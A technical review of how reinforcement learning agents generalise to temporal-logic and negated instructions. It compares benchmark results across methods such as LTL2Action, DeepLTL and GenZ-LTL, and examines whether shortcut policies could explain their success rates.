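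It is a much weaker test of understanding the formula. The letters a and b appear only at the end, so a policy can pick the right belt by checking whether the formula contains an a. The belt then determines the order. In the two-room example, checking for "red" is enough. A policy that reads only which symbols the formula contains, and ignores every operator, would score 100 per cent in both environments.

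A small change to the two rooms would make operators matter. Suppose the red square blocks the only way to the blue square in its room, and compare these two instructions:

- eventually (red and eventually blue)
- (not red) until blue

Both formulas mention red once and then blue once. The first can be satisfied only in the room with the red square, and the second only in the other room. A policy that only checks for "red" would take the same door both times and fail one of the tasks. To pass both, a policy would have to distinguish the two formulas, although it could do so using any of the operators that differ between them.

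### Why receiving the formula is not enough

The simplified belts make the decision easy to learn, since the agent makes one choice and then rides to the result. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested a harder version, ConveyorWorld-k, in which the agent must find its way to a belt, ride it to a room, and visit the squares there for all k propositions in the right order before it gets any reward.

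All the methods that receive the full task became much worse as k increased. In some training runs, the agent learned the task and succeeded every time. In others, it settled on always entering the same room. In the rest, it never learned to get any reward, sometimes because it stayed in the starting room. As k grew, fewer runs had the first outcome and more had one of the other two.

In the middle outcome, the agent receives the deciding symbol but acts as if it had not. This habit is easy to learn because always entering room A earns a reward whenever the last letter is a, which is half the time. To do better, the agent would have to try room B when the letter is b and complete the whole sequence before earning any reward for the change. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the failures to this kind of difficulty with exploration and delayed reward. Starting with easier tasks did not help,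 because many runs failed to learn even those with a single proposition.

An average over runs can hide differences between them. If three runs in ten succeed every time, four always enter the same room and three never leave the start, the average success rate is 50 per cent. Ten runs that all ignore the last letter have the same average. Results for individual runs are therefore needed to tell whether a method learned to use the formula in some runs or in none.

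ZoneEnv-NM is the version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes the green zones, so the agent must look ahead while steering continuously. The table compares the success rates that Jackermeier and colleagues measured in JAXOLOTL for ZoneEnv-NM and ordinary ZoneEnv.

| Method | What the policy receives | Ordinary ZoneEnv | ZoneEnv-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | full task | 95% | 92.7% |
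| DeepLTL | full task | 92% | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal | 96% or 100%, depending on the version | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | full task | 83% | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | current subgoal | 93% | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | full task | 43% | 44.2% |

The two columns use different formulas, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. Still, the myopic methods lose about 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with 2 for StructLTL, 8 for DeepLTL and about 16 for SemLTL. SemLTL's final score is close to those of the myopic methods partly because it was already weaker in the ordinary environment, so judging by the score alone would overstate how far it ignores later subgoals. Its success on Abate and colleagues' conveyor belts shows that its input can carry the necessary information, but the policy apparently has to learn how to use that information anew in each environment.

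LTL2Action receives the full task but does worse than the methods that do not. It does equally badly where no green zones disappear, so its low score is not evidence that it neglects later subgoals in particular.

Scores for individual tasks separate looking ahead from general competence more clearly. Jackermeier and colleagues published such scores for an earlier set of eight finite tasks when they introduced ZoneEnv-NM and StructLTL. Three of the eight require the agent to look ahead. On those three, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49, 65 and 51 per cent of attempts, and StructLTL in 94, 94 and 92 per cent. On the other five, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent. Its average over all eight would be about 81 per cent, which hides the gap between the two groups of tasks.

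StructLTL's results are good evidence that what comes later in the task affects how its agent moves now. They are not evidence that it distinguishes one operator from another. Consider a next-step reader with one extra rule: keep out of purple zones as long as "green" occurs anywhere in the remaining formula. One of the ten finite ZoneEnv-NM tasks in JAXOLOTL is

eventually ((purple or yellow) and eventually ((purple or red) and eventually green)).

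The extra rule makes the agent choose yellow over purple and then red over purple, which leaves the green zones in place for the last step. Going through the other nine formulas, the rule never prevents a solution. In one of them, green appears only as something to avoid:

(not green) until ((red or purple) and ((not green) until yellow)).

The agent has no reason to avoid purple in this task, and entering it would even remove the hazard. But avoiding purple does no harm, because the agent can go to red instead. A policy that confused needing green with having to avoid it would at worst take longer.

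The formula "(not green) until purple" would expose the confusion, but none of the ten tasks has this form. An agent that reads the formula correctly would drive to a purple zone, while one that follows the rule would stay away from purple and never finish.

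## Tests on longer formulas, new symbols and new shapes

Most of the test formulas so far come from the generator that produced the training formulas, or from short hand-written lists. Researchers have also tested agents on formulas outside the training range, with new symbols, more stages or a different arrangement of operators. Each of these changes rules out some explanations of a high score but not others.

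| What is new in the test | What the test can rule out | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular formula | stored answers to whole formulas | any habit that fits the generator's output |
| The symbols | habits tied to particular letters or colours | a fixed role for each position in the formula |
| The length | a policy that copes only with the trained number of stages | reading the nearest stages while progression updates the formula |
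| The shape | a fixed role for each position | a symbolic front end that turns the new shape into a familiar input |

### Longer formulas for LTL2Action

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested longer formulas in LetterWorld in 2021. The training formulas had up to two avoidance sequences of three stages each, and the longer test formulas had either one sequence of six stages or three sequences of two stages. Each of these test formulas has 12 positions for letters. Because letters can't repeat, each formula uses all 12 letters, and the generator's rules allow nothing longer.

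The table gives the average total reward over 30 training runs, with the discounted return in brackets. Total reward here is the success rate minus the violation rate. The sequence encoder is a network that processes the formula as a string, one symbol at a time.

| Agent | Familiar sizes | Six stages | Three sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph encoder with progression | 0.98 (0.66) | 0.98 (0.33) | 0.57 (0.14) |
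| Sequence encoder with progression | 0.89 (0.63) | 0.42 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.25) |
| Sequence encoder without progression | 0.32 (0.22) | −0.03 (−0.01) | −0.35 (−0.16) |
| Myopic baseline | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.11) |

The graph encoder performed no worse on six-stage formulas. Its discounted return halved to 0.33, but longer tasks take more steps even for a perfect agent, and 0.33 corresponds to finishing at about step 18, or three steps per goal. The sequence encoder used the same progression code and still fell from 0.89 to 0.42, so progression alone does not explain the graph encoder's result.

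With three sequences, the graph encoder had no advantage. A total reward of 0.57 means a success rate between 57 per cent (if all the unsuccessful episodes ran out of time) and 78 per cent (if they all ended in a violation). The agent without progression provides little evidence about the effect of length, because it scored only 0.32 on tasks of familiar size.

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested agents on partially-ordered tasks with up to fifteen stages, after training on at most five. The graph encoder's total reward was 0.97 and the sequence encoder's was 0.29. On tasks with twelve sequences, compared with at most four in training, the graph encoder scored 0.98 and the sequence encoder 0.99.

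On the fifteen-stage tasks, the agent with the graph encoder succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with an average discounted return of 0.0074. Any success within the usual 75 steps gives a return of at least 0.0097, so the test must have allowed more time. Extra time also helps an agent that ignores the formula, but a blind tour of the grid would need about 245 steps to complete a single sequence of fifteen letters, and a return of 0.0074 corresponds to finishing at about step 79. The agent was therefore using the formula to choose where to go.

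### How much of a long formula reaches the policy

The graph encoder cannot use all of a six-stage formula at once. In its syntax tree, the first "until" is the root. One edge below it are the "not" and the "and", and two edges below it are the first hazard, the first goal and the second "until". Each further stage starts two edges lower, so the letters of stage n are 2n edges below the root. (The last goal is one edge higher, because no "and" stands above it.)

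The encoder's eight rounds carry information up eight edges. A letter in stage n is 2n edges below the root, so only letters in the first four stages can affect the root's vector. Replacing all the letters in stages five and six would therefore not change how the agent acts at the start of the episode. In the fifteen-stage tasks, at least one "and" joins the sequences above their first operators. This puts each letter at least one edge further from the root, so only three stages of any sequence are within range.

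Progression makes up for this. When the agent reaches the first goal, the formula becomes "the last five stages, or the original formula". The tree is now larger, but the remaining stages have their own branch, where each is closer to the root. By the time the agent needs the letters of stages five and six, they are within range. A policy that reads only the nearest few stages can therefore score 0.98 on six-stage formulas. Even the next-step reader would succeed, given enough time. The result shows that local reading plus progression is enough for these tasks, but it cannot show that the network understands a six-stage formula as a whole.

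In the three-sequence test, by contrast, every letter is at most six edges below the root, so the entire formula can affect the agent's first move. The limit of eight rounds therefore cannot explain why the graph encoder's score dropped to 0.57 on this test.

One possible reason is that the network had never had to combine three sequences. Another is that the task is harder, since three hazards cover six squares of the grid at the start, compared with at most four in training. The myopic baseline provides a rough check, because its input has the same format for every formula, with one label per letter. Its score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.58, so some of the graph encoder's drop in score may come from the harder navigation. However, three dangerous letters at once were new to the myopic baseline too.

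### New symbols in familiar positions

LTL2Action normally gives each letter its own entry in a fixed list, so the entry for a new letter would be untrained. In a separate experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues instead represented each letter by a random point on a sphere. They used the same three coordinates for the letter in the formula and on the grid, so the agent could find a letter by matching coordinates.

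They trained this agent on two-stage avoidance tasks with 12 letters, then tested it on formulas with the same structure. Its mean return was 0.667 when half the letters were new. When all of them were new, it was 0.607, compared with −0.374 for random moves.

These figures appear to be undiscounted. An agent equally likely to touch any of the formula's four letters next would satisfy a two-stage task 3 times in 10 and violate it 7 times in 10, for a total reward of −0.4, which is close to the random agent's score. If the figures are undiscounted, the trained agent succeeded on 61 to 80 per cent of tasks with entirely new letters. Policies that ignore the formula average 0 at best, so the agent was clearly using letters it had not seen in training.

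How much the new letters hurt the agent's performance is harder to estimate, because Vaezipoor and colleagues give no score for this agent on its original 12 letters. Some of the random points that represent letters are bound to lie close together, and the agent might confuse those letters even after training on them.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces random coordinates with meaningful ones. In its version of ZoneEnv, the proposition for entering a blue zone is at(0, 0, 1), where the numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue. A small network turns any such triple into a vector, so a new colour doesn't need its own entry. The agent's lidar uses the same three numbers to report the colour of the nearest zone in each direction.

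The agent was trained on 1,331 colours and tested on 1,000 others. Across six finite tasks, its success rates were 97.4 to 100 per cent with the training colours and 98.4 to 99.8 per cent with the new ones. DeepLTL and a related system, LTL-GNN, learn a separate vector for each proposition or combination of propositions, and they failed to generalise to unseen ones.

The counts, 11³ and 10³, suggest that both sets of colours form regular grids. If the grids interleave, every new colour lies between familiar ones and is easier to handle than a colour outside the trained range.

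A second environment, FalloutWorld, gives stronger evidence that the agent uses the symbols in its instruction. The agent moves on a grid with a radiation field, and the propositions in its instructions name a location to enter or a radiation level to exceed. It observes its own position and the radiation but no markers for the goals, so it can learn where to go only from the coordinates in the formula. Cloete and colleagues trained the agent on 228 propositions and tested it on 226 new ones, and no task's success rate changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

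These results rule out habits tied to particular symbols. They do not show how the network interprets operators, because the symbolic front end has already sorted the conditions into those to reach and those to avoid. The position reader, which gives each slot a fixed role, would do as well with new colours as with old ones.

### New shapes that are also longer

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on formulas from inside and outside the training distribution. Four appeared earlier in this report. The fifth, RAD-embeddings, first trains a network to represent finite automata as vectors and then trains a policy on those vectors. The tests use LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a simulated robot arm that moves its gripper between coloured regions.

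One of the familiar formulas for LetterWorld is

(not (a or b)) until (c and ((not (d or e)) until f)).

One of the unfamiliar ones is

(not b) until ((c or d) and ((not e) until (f and eventually (g and ((not h) until (i and eventually l)))))).

The second formula has a new shape, but it also has five goals instead of two. Across the whole test, the five familiar formulas in each environment require 2.6 goals on average, and each of the five unfamiliar ones requires five. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL's successful episodes took 6.8 steps on the familiar formulas and 13.1 on the unfamiliar ones.

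A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, even if it reads every formula perfectly. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose an agent has the same chance of completing each goal, whatever the formula. If it succeeds on a fraction s of tasks with 2.6 goals, it should succeed on s raised to the power 5/2.6 of tasks with five goals. For DeepLTL in LetterWorld, the predicted success rate is 0.83 to the power 1.92, or 0.70.

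The table shows the measured success rates in per cent, from familiar to unfamiliar formulas. The number in brackets is the model's prediction for the unfamiliar formulas.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 → 1 (36) | 58 → 4 (35) | 37 → 0 (15) |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 → 66 (59) | 85 → 63 (73) | 90 → 82 (82) |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 → 79 (83) | 92 → 69 (85) | 96 → 75 (92) |
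| DeepLTL | 83 → 70 (70) | 84 → 71 (72) | 98 → 95 (96) |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 94 (96) | 98 → 96 (96) | 100 → 100 (100) |

Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to new automaton structures and longer subgoal sequences. For DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, the extra goals alone could account for nearly all of the decline. This estimate is crude, since goals differ in difficulty and a close match could be a coincidence, but it makes the declines weak evidence that these agents struggle with new shapes. The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar formulas hardly applies to GenZ-LTL, because its network receives only one subgoal at a time.

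RAD-embeddings did worse than the model predicts in ZoneEnv and with the robot arm. In ZoneEnv, this was partly because the agent was slow. Its successful episodes on unfamiliar formulas took 715 of the 1,000 steps allowed, and the share of attempts that ended with neither success nor a violation rose from 2 to 16 per cent.

LTL2Action fell far below the prediction everywhere. In LetterWorld, 76 per cent of its attempts on unfamiliar formulas ended with neither success nor a violation. The 75-step time limit was reasonable, since GenZ-LTL needed only 13 steps. If the graph encoder kept its original eight rounds, its range can't explain the poor results either, because only the final l in the unfamiliar formula above is more than eight edges below the root. LTL2Action's network has to work with the syntax itself, and its results are the clearest sign in the benchmark that unfamiliar syntax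 caused a failure.

### Separating length from unfamiliarity

Long formulas with a simple shape offer one way to separate the effect of length from that of shape. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GenZ-LTL, reports tests in ZoneEnv on chains of up to 12 goals, such as "eventually (blue and eventually (green and …))". LTL2Action did better on these than DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the chains' simple graph structure. On four complex formulas that mix operators, LTL2Action succeeded on only 3 to 36 per cent of attempts, compared with 78 to 91 per cent for DeepLTL.

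The time limit is another possible explanation. The chain test allowed twice as many steps as the test with complex formulas, where LTL2Action's successful episodes took about 850 to 930 of the 1,000 steps. On three of the four complex formulas, LTL2Action violated the formula in at most 2 per cent of attempts. Most of its failures on those three were episodes that ran out of time, so a longer limit might have raised those scores as well.

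SpecRLBench includes a test in which the unfamiliar formulas are easier. In LetterWorld, it varies the chain from 2 to 10 goals and adds alternatives to each goal, turning "eventually (d and eventually g)" into "eventually ((c or d) and eventually (g or h))". Any route that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, and the agent has four squares to choose from for each goal instead of two. An agent that understood "or" should do at least as well on the second formula as on the first.

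LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often as the number of alternatives grew. Greater difficulty cannot explain this, so it is better evidence than the main comparison that the agents have trouble with unfamiliar input. When they succeeded, they often needed fewer steps per goal, which suggests that they took advantage of the alternatives at least some of the time.

Longer chains without alternatives also lowered the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL, but a longer chain is itself a harder task. Avoidance formulas likewise become harder tasks when "or" adds hazards. All the methods succeeded less often on these formulas as the number of hazards grew, including GenZ-LTL, which had the fewest violations.

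To control for difficulty, a comparison could give two agents the same test after different training. One LTL2Action agent would train on all nine shapes of avoidance task, and another would train for just as long on eight of them, without the shape that joins two two-stage sequences. Both would then attempt the same formulas of that shape, in the same layouts and from the same starting squares. The goals, hazards and shortest routes would be identical, so a consistent difference across many training runs would measure how much worse an agent performs when the shape is unfamiliar.

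The experimenter would also have to watch for the missing shape during training, because progression can produce it. An agent working on two three-stage sequences might reach the first goal of each and then step on both outer hazards. That would rule out starting either sequence again and leave exactly two two-stage sequences. The training program would have to end such episodes before the network received the formula.

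The same design works for formula length. One agent could train on sequences of up to six stages and another on sequences of up to three. Both would then attempt the six-stage formulas.

With DeepLTL, the experimenter would have to withhold reach-avoid sequences instead of formula shapes. Consider these two formulas:

- (not a) until (b and eventually c)
- ((not a) until b) and eventually (b and eventually c)

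The two formulas have different shapes but the same meaning. The symbolic code can turn both into "reach b, avoid a" followed by "reach c". When it does, a network trained on one formula has already received the input it gets for the other.

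## Negation and disjunction applied to unseen objects

PlatoLTL and LTL2Action handled colours and letters missing from their training, but neither had to infer what "not" does to a new symbol. A more direct test is to give the network the operator itself, train it on "not" with some objects, and then test it on "not" with others.

### Negation in a simulated room

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test with English instructions. The agent starts each episode in a simulated 3D room with two objects. If told to find a box, it earns a reward by approaching the box and looking at it. If told to find something that is not a box, it has to do the same with the other object. A random choice succeeds half the time.

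The agent practised positive instructions with every object, but negated instructions with only 6, 40 or 100 objects. The test used negated instructions about eight other objects, such as a teddy and a racket. The agent had learned to find these, but had never received a negated instruction about them in training.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on the eight held-out objects |
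|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six training objects, the agent learned the training instructions perfectly but scored 40 per cent on the new ones, which is worse than chance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a single name for the other five training objects. That rule fits the training episodes as well as the correct one, but it doesn't cover "not racket". An agent that recognised "racket" and overlooked "not" would score 0 per cent, so the actual score suggests that the agent sometimes guessed and sometimes went to the named object.

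Verbs were much easier than negation. After learning to find a set of objects and to lift about 30 of them, the same kind of agent lifted 12 others on request with near-perfect accuracy. Negation needed far more examples to reach a lower score, and later researchers concluded from this that an agent needs about 100 negated instructions. Hill and colleagues did not claim this, and their agent was already above chance with 40. The set of 100 consists largely of furniture and household goods absent from the set of 40, so the kind of object, as well as the number, may have contributed to the improvement.

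### A small logic and six objects

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether six objects could be enough. They wrote their instructions in task temporal logic, a small fragment of LTL in which the basic tasks take three forms:

- "wood" means reach wood.
- "wood ∼" means reach something other than wood.
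- "wood ∨ iron" means reach either of them.

Longer formulas put these tasks in sequence or offer a choice between sequences. A symbolic module breaks up the formula and passes the network one basic task at a time, each with at most two objects and one operator, so the network never has to keep track of order.

Unlike the usual negation, "wood ∼" requires the agent to reach an object other than wood, so standing on bare floor does not satisfy it. In LTL, it would be "eventually (some other object is reached and wood is not)". It specifies a goal, whereas "(not wood) until iron" specifies something to avoid on the way to one. León and colleagues gave "∼" this meaning so that they could compare their results with those of Hill and colleagues.

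They also put the negation sign after the object to help training. When the sign came first, the agent tended to learn only the positive tasks and could get stuck there. With the sign second, "wood" and "wood ∼" begin identically, so the network has to process both positions to tell them apart.

Most of the results come from a grid modelled on Minecraft. Each object is a random pattern of 9 by 9 grey pixels, and the instruction appears as an extra row of pictures above the map. The test objects are new patterns, but an agent can still find one by matching its picture in the instruction to the one on the map. The smaller training set has 6 objects, which gives 6 positive instructions, 6 negated ones and 30 disjunctions, and the larger has 20 objects.

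In a second environment, MiniGrid, the objects are coloured shapes and the instructions are text, so the agent has to learn what the words mean. León and colleagues trained it on positive instructions about all the objects. They restricted only negation and disjunction to the 6 or 20 objects, as Hill and colleagues had restricted negation.

### Reliable and deceptive instructions

Training maps contain two to eight objects. On a map with eight different objects, seven satisfy "wood ∼", so an agent can usually succeed by walking to the nearest object. León and colleagues therefore tested negation on maps with only two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1.

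Suppose iron carries the reward and mud the penalty. A reliable instruction is "iron" or "mud ∼". A deceptive instruction, "mud" or "iron ∼", directs the agent to the penalty. The rewards are the same in both cases.

An agent whose actions do not depend on the instructions must earn the same average reward whether they are reliable or deceptive. An agent that follows instructions should earn more when they are reliable. An agent that recognises the pictured object but overlooks "∼" earns more from reliable instructions when they are positive, but more from deceptive ones when they are negated.

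León and colleagues compared several networks that differ in how they process the image. They designed the matched network themselves to fit the size of the grid's tiles. The Atari network is a standard design first used for video games, and the ResNet comes from the study by Hill and colleagues. The table gives average rewards for new objects on the Minecraft-like maps, with reliable instructions before the slash and deceptive ones after it. A random walker scores 1. The disjunction maps have four objects, two of which carry a reward.

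| Instruction | Training objects | Atari network | ResNet | Matched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 6 | 3.89 / 3.92 | 3.72 / 3.42 | 3.25 / 0.26 |
| Positive | 20 | 4.14 / 4.16 | 3.30 / 1.10 | 5.43 / 0.11 |
| Negated | 6 | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.52 / 3.49 | 2.20 / 0.44 |
| Negated | 20 | 3.94 / 3.97 | 3.09 / 1.26 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| Disjunction | 6 | 2.56 / 2.59 | 2.29 / 2.51 | 2.23 / 0.57 |
| Disjunction | 20 | 2.63 / 2.68 | 2.16 / 2.23 | 3.53 / 0.44 |

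On these maps, the Atari network's behaviour did not depend on the instruction. It earned the same average reward whether the instruction was right or wrong. An agent that followed half its instructions and did the opposite of the other half could also produce equal averages, but this is unlikely because the five training runs were nearly identical.

The network may not ignore instructions completely, though. When the instruction named two objects and only the first was on the map, it earned 3.39 with reliable instructions and 2.12 with deceptive ones. A network may also still encode an instruction that it ignores. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, a study of robot policies that take instructions in English, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could recover the identity of the newly requested object from the network's internal activity, although the robot mostly picked up the object it associated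 with the scene.

The matched network's results show that its behaviour depends on the negation operator, "∼". If "∼" had no effect, the network's negated scores would be roughly its positive scores swapped, about 0.26 with reliable instructions and 3.25 with deceptive ones. Instead they were 2.20 and 0.44. The instructions "iron" and "iron ∼" differ only in the operator, and the agent tended to go to iron under the first and to the other object under the second. It did this with objects that were not in its training.

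### Why the agent that ignores instructions earned more

The ranking was reversed on ordinary test maps, where the Atari network scored 2.87 and the matched network 1.80 after training on six objects. These scores alone would favor the Atari network, even though it ignores its instructions.

This can happen because touching a wrong object reduces the reward by 1 but does not end the episode, while every step reduces it by 0.1. Ten wasted steps therefore lose as much reward as one mistake, and an agent that moves quickly from object to object can score higher than one that follows the instruction slowly.

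Tests on longer formulas with new objects gave some evidence of this difference in speed. After training on six objects, the Atari network needed about 26 moves per formula and the matched network 49, but the matched network earned more reward (3.08 against 2.45). After training on 20 objects, the Atari network needed 21 moves and earned 2.99, while the matched network needed 33 moves and earned 7.45. The symbolic module handled the order of the tasks for both networks.

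When both networks had trained on six objects and instructions were reliable, the Atari network earned more reward than the matched network, even on the two-object maps. Only a comparison with the results under deceptive instructions shows which agent was following the instructions.

### How much the runs differed

Each average comes from five training runs, and with six training objects the matched network's runs varied widely. Its positive scores of 3.25 and 0.26 have standard deviations of 1.89 and 1.88, and its negated scores of 2.20 and 0.44 have standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.38. The Atari network's standard deviations were at most 0.18 on the same four tests.

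The matched network's gap on negated instructions is about three times its standard error, assuming the two conditions are independent. That is reasonable evidence of an average effect, but León and colleagues do not give the scores of individual runs, so some of the five may have learned negation while others did not. The evidence is much stronger with 20 training objects, where the negated scores are 4.40 and 0.14, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.05.

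The paper's standard deviations for disjunction are less trustworthy. Seven of the eight in the row for 6 training objects reappear unchanged in the row for 20, which looks like a copying error. For example, the matched network with reliable instructions has a standard deviation of 4.79 in both rows.

### What disjunction can show

Disjunction is a weaker test than negation of whether an agent reads the operator. An agent can satisfy "wood or iron" by going to any object that appears in the instruction, without learning what "or" means. The set-of-symbols reader would do this, and it would also follow positive instructions correctly, so only negation would show that it ignores the operator.

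Some networks still failed. With 20 training objects, the ResNet followed positive and negated instructions on the Minecraft-like maps but not disjunctive ones, on which it scored 2.16 and 2.23, so an agent can evidently learn to use one operator and not another.

The failure in MiniGrid was more specific. The ResNet trained on 20 objects mostly treated "a or b" as "a". It appeared to handle disjunction well when both named objects were on the map, with scores of 5.03 and 1.75, because going to the first object always earned the reward. When León and colleagues put only one of the two on the map, the scores were 6.14 and 1.49 if it was the first one named, and 2.60 and 2.37 if it was the second.

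León and colleagues had anticipated a bias of this kind. They found that training had to include maps with only one of the two objects, as well as maps with both, to keep the agent from favouring a position in the instruction. This network was still biased despite that precaution.

### Why the two studies disagree

León and colleagues give two reasons why their agents needed fewer examples than those of Hill and colleagues, one of which is how well the network's first layers fit the environment. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and applies the same weights at each position. In the network matched to the environment, the windows are 3 pixels wide and move 3 pixels at a time, so two layers reduce each 9-by-9 tile to a single position in the output without mixing tiles. The same object then produces the same values wherever it appears, including in the instruction row.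 The Atari network's windows are 8 pixels wide and move 4 at a time, so they cross the borders between tiles, and an object's values depend on its position and its neighbours. This probably makes it harder to match an unfamiliar object to its picture in the instruction.

Results in MiniGrid support this explanation. Its tiles are 8 pixels wide, which suits the Atari network. With six training objects, that network, which had ignored negated instructions in the Minecraft-like grid, scored 2.83 with reliable ones and 0.44 with deceptive ones. The ResNet, which fits the tiles badly, scored about the same with both (3.02 and 2.97).

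Training the matched layers was not essential. In one version, León and colleagues left them at random values and trained only the rest of the network. With six objects in the Minecraft-like grid, this version scored 2.23 and 1.04 on negated instructions. León and colleagues conclude in the 2022 version of the paper that choosing the right convolutional layers can matter more than training them.

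However, a good fit is not always necessary. With 20 training objects in MiniGrid, the badly fitting ResNet did as well as the matched network on negated instructions, scoring 5.05 and 0.20. The comparison also covers only a few designs, which differ in size and depth as well as in fit.

The other reason is when training stops. León and colleagues repeatedly tested each agent on six validation objects, separate from the training and test objects, and kept the version that earned the most reward. To measure the effect of this selection, they also trained a ResNet on 20 objects in the Minecraft-like grid until it stopped improving on the training tasks.

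| Version of the ResNet | Positive: reliable / deceptive | Negated: reliable / deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with validation objects | 3.30 / 1.10 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
| Trained to the end | 3.08 / 1.34 | 1.18 / 1.61 |

The fully trained agent still followed positive instructions, but it did better with negated ones when they were deceptive. An agent that recognised the object but overlooked "∼" would behave this way. The result also resembles Hill and colleagues' below-chance result with six objects. On this account, their agents may have been able to apply "not" to new objects earlier in training, then lost the ability as they fitted the training instructions more closely.

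This is a plausible explanation of the disagreement, but León and colleagues tested it only in their own grid. Neither study used early stopping in the 3D room, where an agent must recognise objects from changing angles. Early stopping was also not enough without suitable layers or more training objects, since the ResNet trained on six objects ignored negated instructions even with validation.

The claim that six negated examples are enough needs some qualification too. León and colleagues did not train the weights on the six validation objects, but they used tasks about those objects to choose which weights to keep. The matched network also has the tile size built into it, and they acknowledge that this kind of knowledge is not directly available in the real world.

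### Negation as something to avoid

A later study, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021), uses "not" in its usual sense. Its agents receive instructions such as "−grass U +axe" (avoid grass until you reach an axe). Every object carries a plus or a minus sign, so positive and negative instructions have the same length. Because training also includes instructions such as "+soil U +axe" (move over soil until you reach an axe), an agent cannot assume that the object before "U" is a hazard.

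The study's main purpose was to test a new network design, the latent-goal network. In a standard network, most layers receive both the instruction and the observation. A latent-goal network has one stream that processes the observation alone, and another that combines it with the instruction and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, typically 16, representing the current goal. The layers that choose the action receive both streams. On maps of 22 by 22 squares, larger than any in training, the best latent-goal network scored 33 per cent higher than the best standard one in the Minecraft-like grid, and 22 per cent higher in MiniGrid.

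León and colleagues then checked whether the agents were using the negated condition. They tested the agents on 200 Minecraft-like maps with new objects and always rewarded them for avoiding c until they reached p. The instruction either was correct, left out c, or was deceptive, with a plus in front of c instead of a minus. A random walker scores 12.5.

| Central part of the network | Design | Avoid c until p | Reach p | Move over c until p |
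|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | standard | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected layer | latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention | standard | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention | latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | standard | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet | latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Relation network | standard | 14.0 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Relation network | latent goal | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.6 |

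This experiment can detect a position reader, a policy that treats whatever is to the left of "until" as a hazard and so would score the same with "−c" as with "+c". The fully connected network with a latent goal scored 70.6 with "−c" and 11.0 with "+c", so its behaviour depended on the sign. It also used the identity of the hazard, because its score fell to 18.0 when the instruction left c out (middle column).

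The standard PrediNet, a network designed to represent relations between objects, behaved differently. Telling it to avoid c did not help (17.5 against 19.9 without that information), but telling it to move over c lowered its score to 8.2. It seems to have treated "+c" as a place to go and made no use of "−c". Both relation networks showed the same pattern but scored lower.

León and colleagues consider this the first evidence that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning can learn classical negation and apply it to new instructions. The evidence supports them for the better networks. However, training was much broader than in the earlier study, with at least 200,000 possible training tasks, so the results don't show that a few examples are enough. The experiments also don't test whether the network understands "until", which appears in the middle of every basic task.

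The MiniGrid part of the study comes closest to the working definition of compositional understanding. If a test instruction is to avoid orange lava, "orange" and "lava" occurred in training only in instructions to reach something, so the agent has to treat a known goal as a hazard. On the smallest maps, the best network scored 26.1 on unseen instructions and 32.1 on training instructions, on a scale where 100 is the best single run. But León and colleagues ran the check with deceptive instructions only in the Minecraft-like grid. The MiniGrid scores average several types of task, and some of the reward may come from finding the goal without avoiding the hazard.

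### Known operators in new positions

In all these experiments, the agents encountered the operator during training, and only its combination with certain objects was new. Withholding an operator completely would not fairly test compositional understanding, because a network cannot learn the meaning of a symbol it has never encountered. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) likewise requires every element and rule in such a test to have occurred in training.

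Robots with pretrained language models are a partial exception, since they may have learned "except" from text without practising it in action. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested robot policies on instructions with exclusions, such as handing over any tool except the knife. Their method raised the success rate of one policy, π0.5, from 2.60 to 88.45 per cent in simulation. They trained additional layers on negated instructions paired with images, so the improvement shows that negation can be taught without new robot demonstrations, but not that the policy worked it out by itself.

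A harder but still fair test puts a known operator in a new position. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this on networks that had to find values that make a logical formula true, rather than control an agent. Some networks, for example, were trained on formulas that contained both "not" and "or" but never applied "not" to an "or" expression. Standard Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, then failed on even the simplest formulas with the missing combination. Networks with built-in information about the formula's structure did better in two of three cases, but still worse than on other new combinations.

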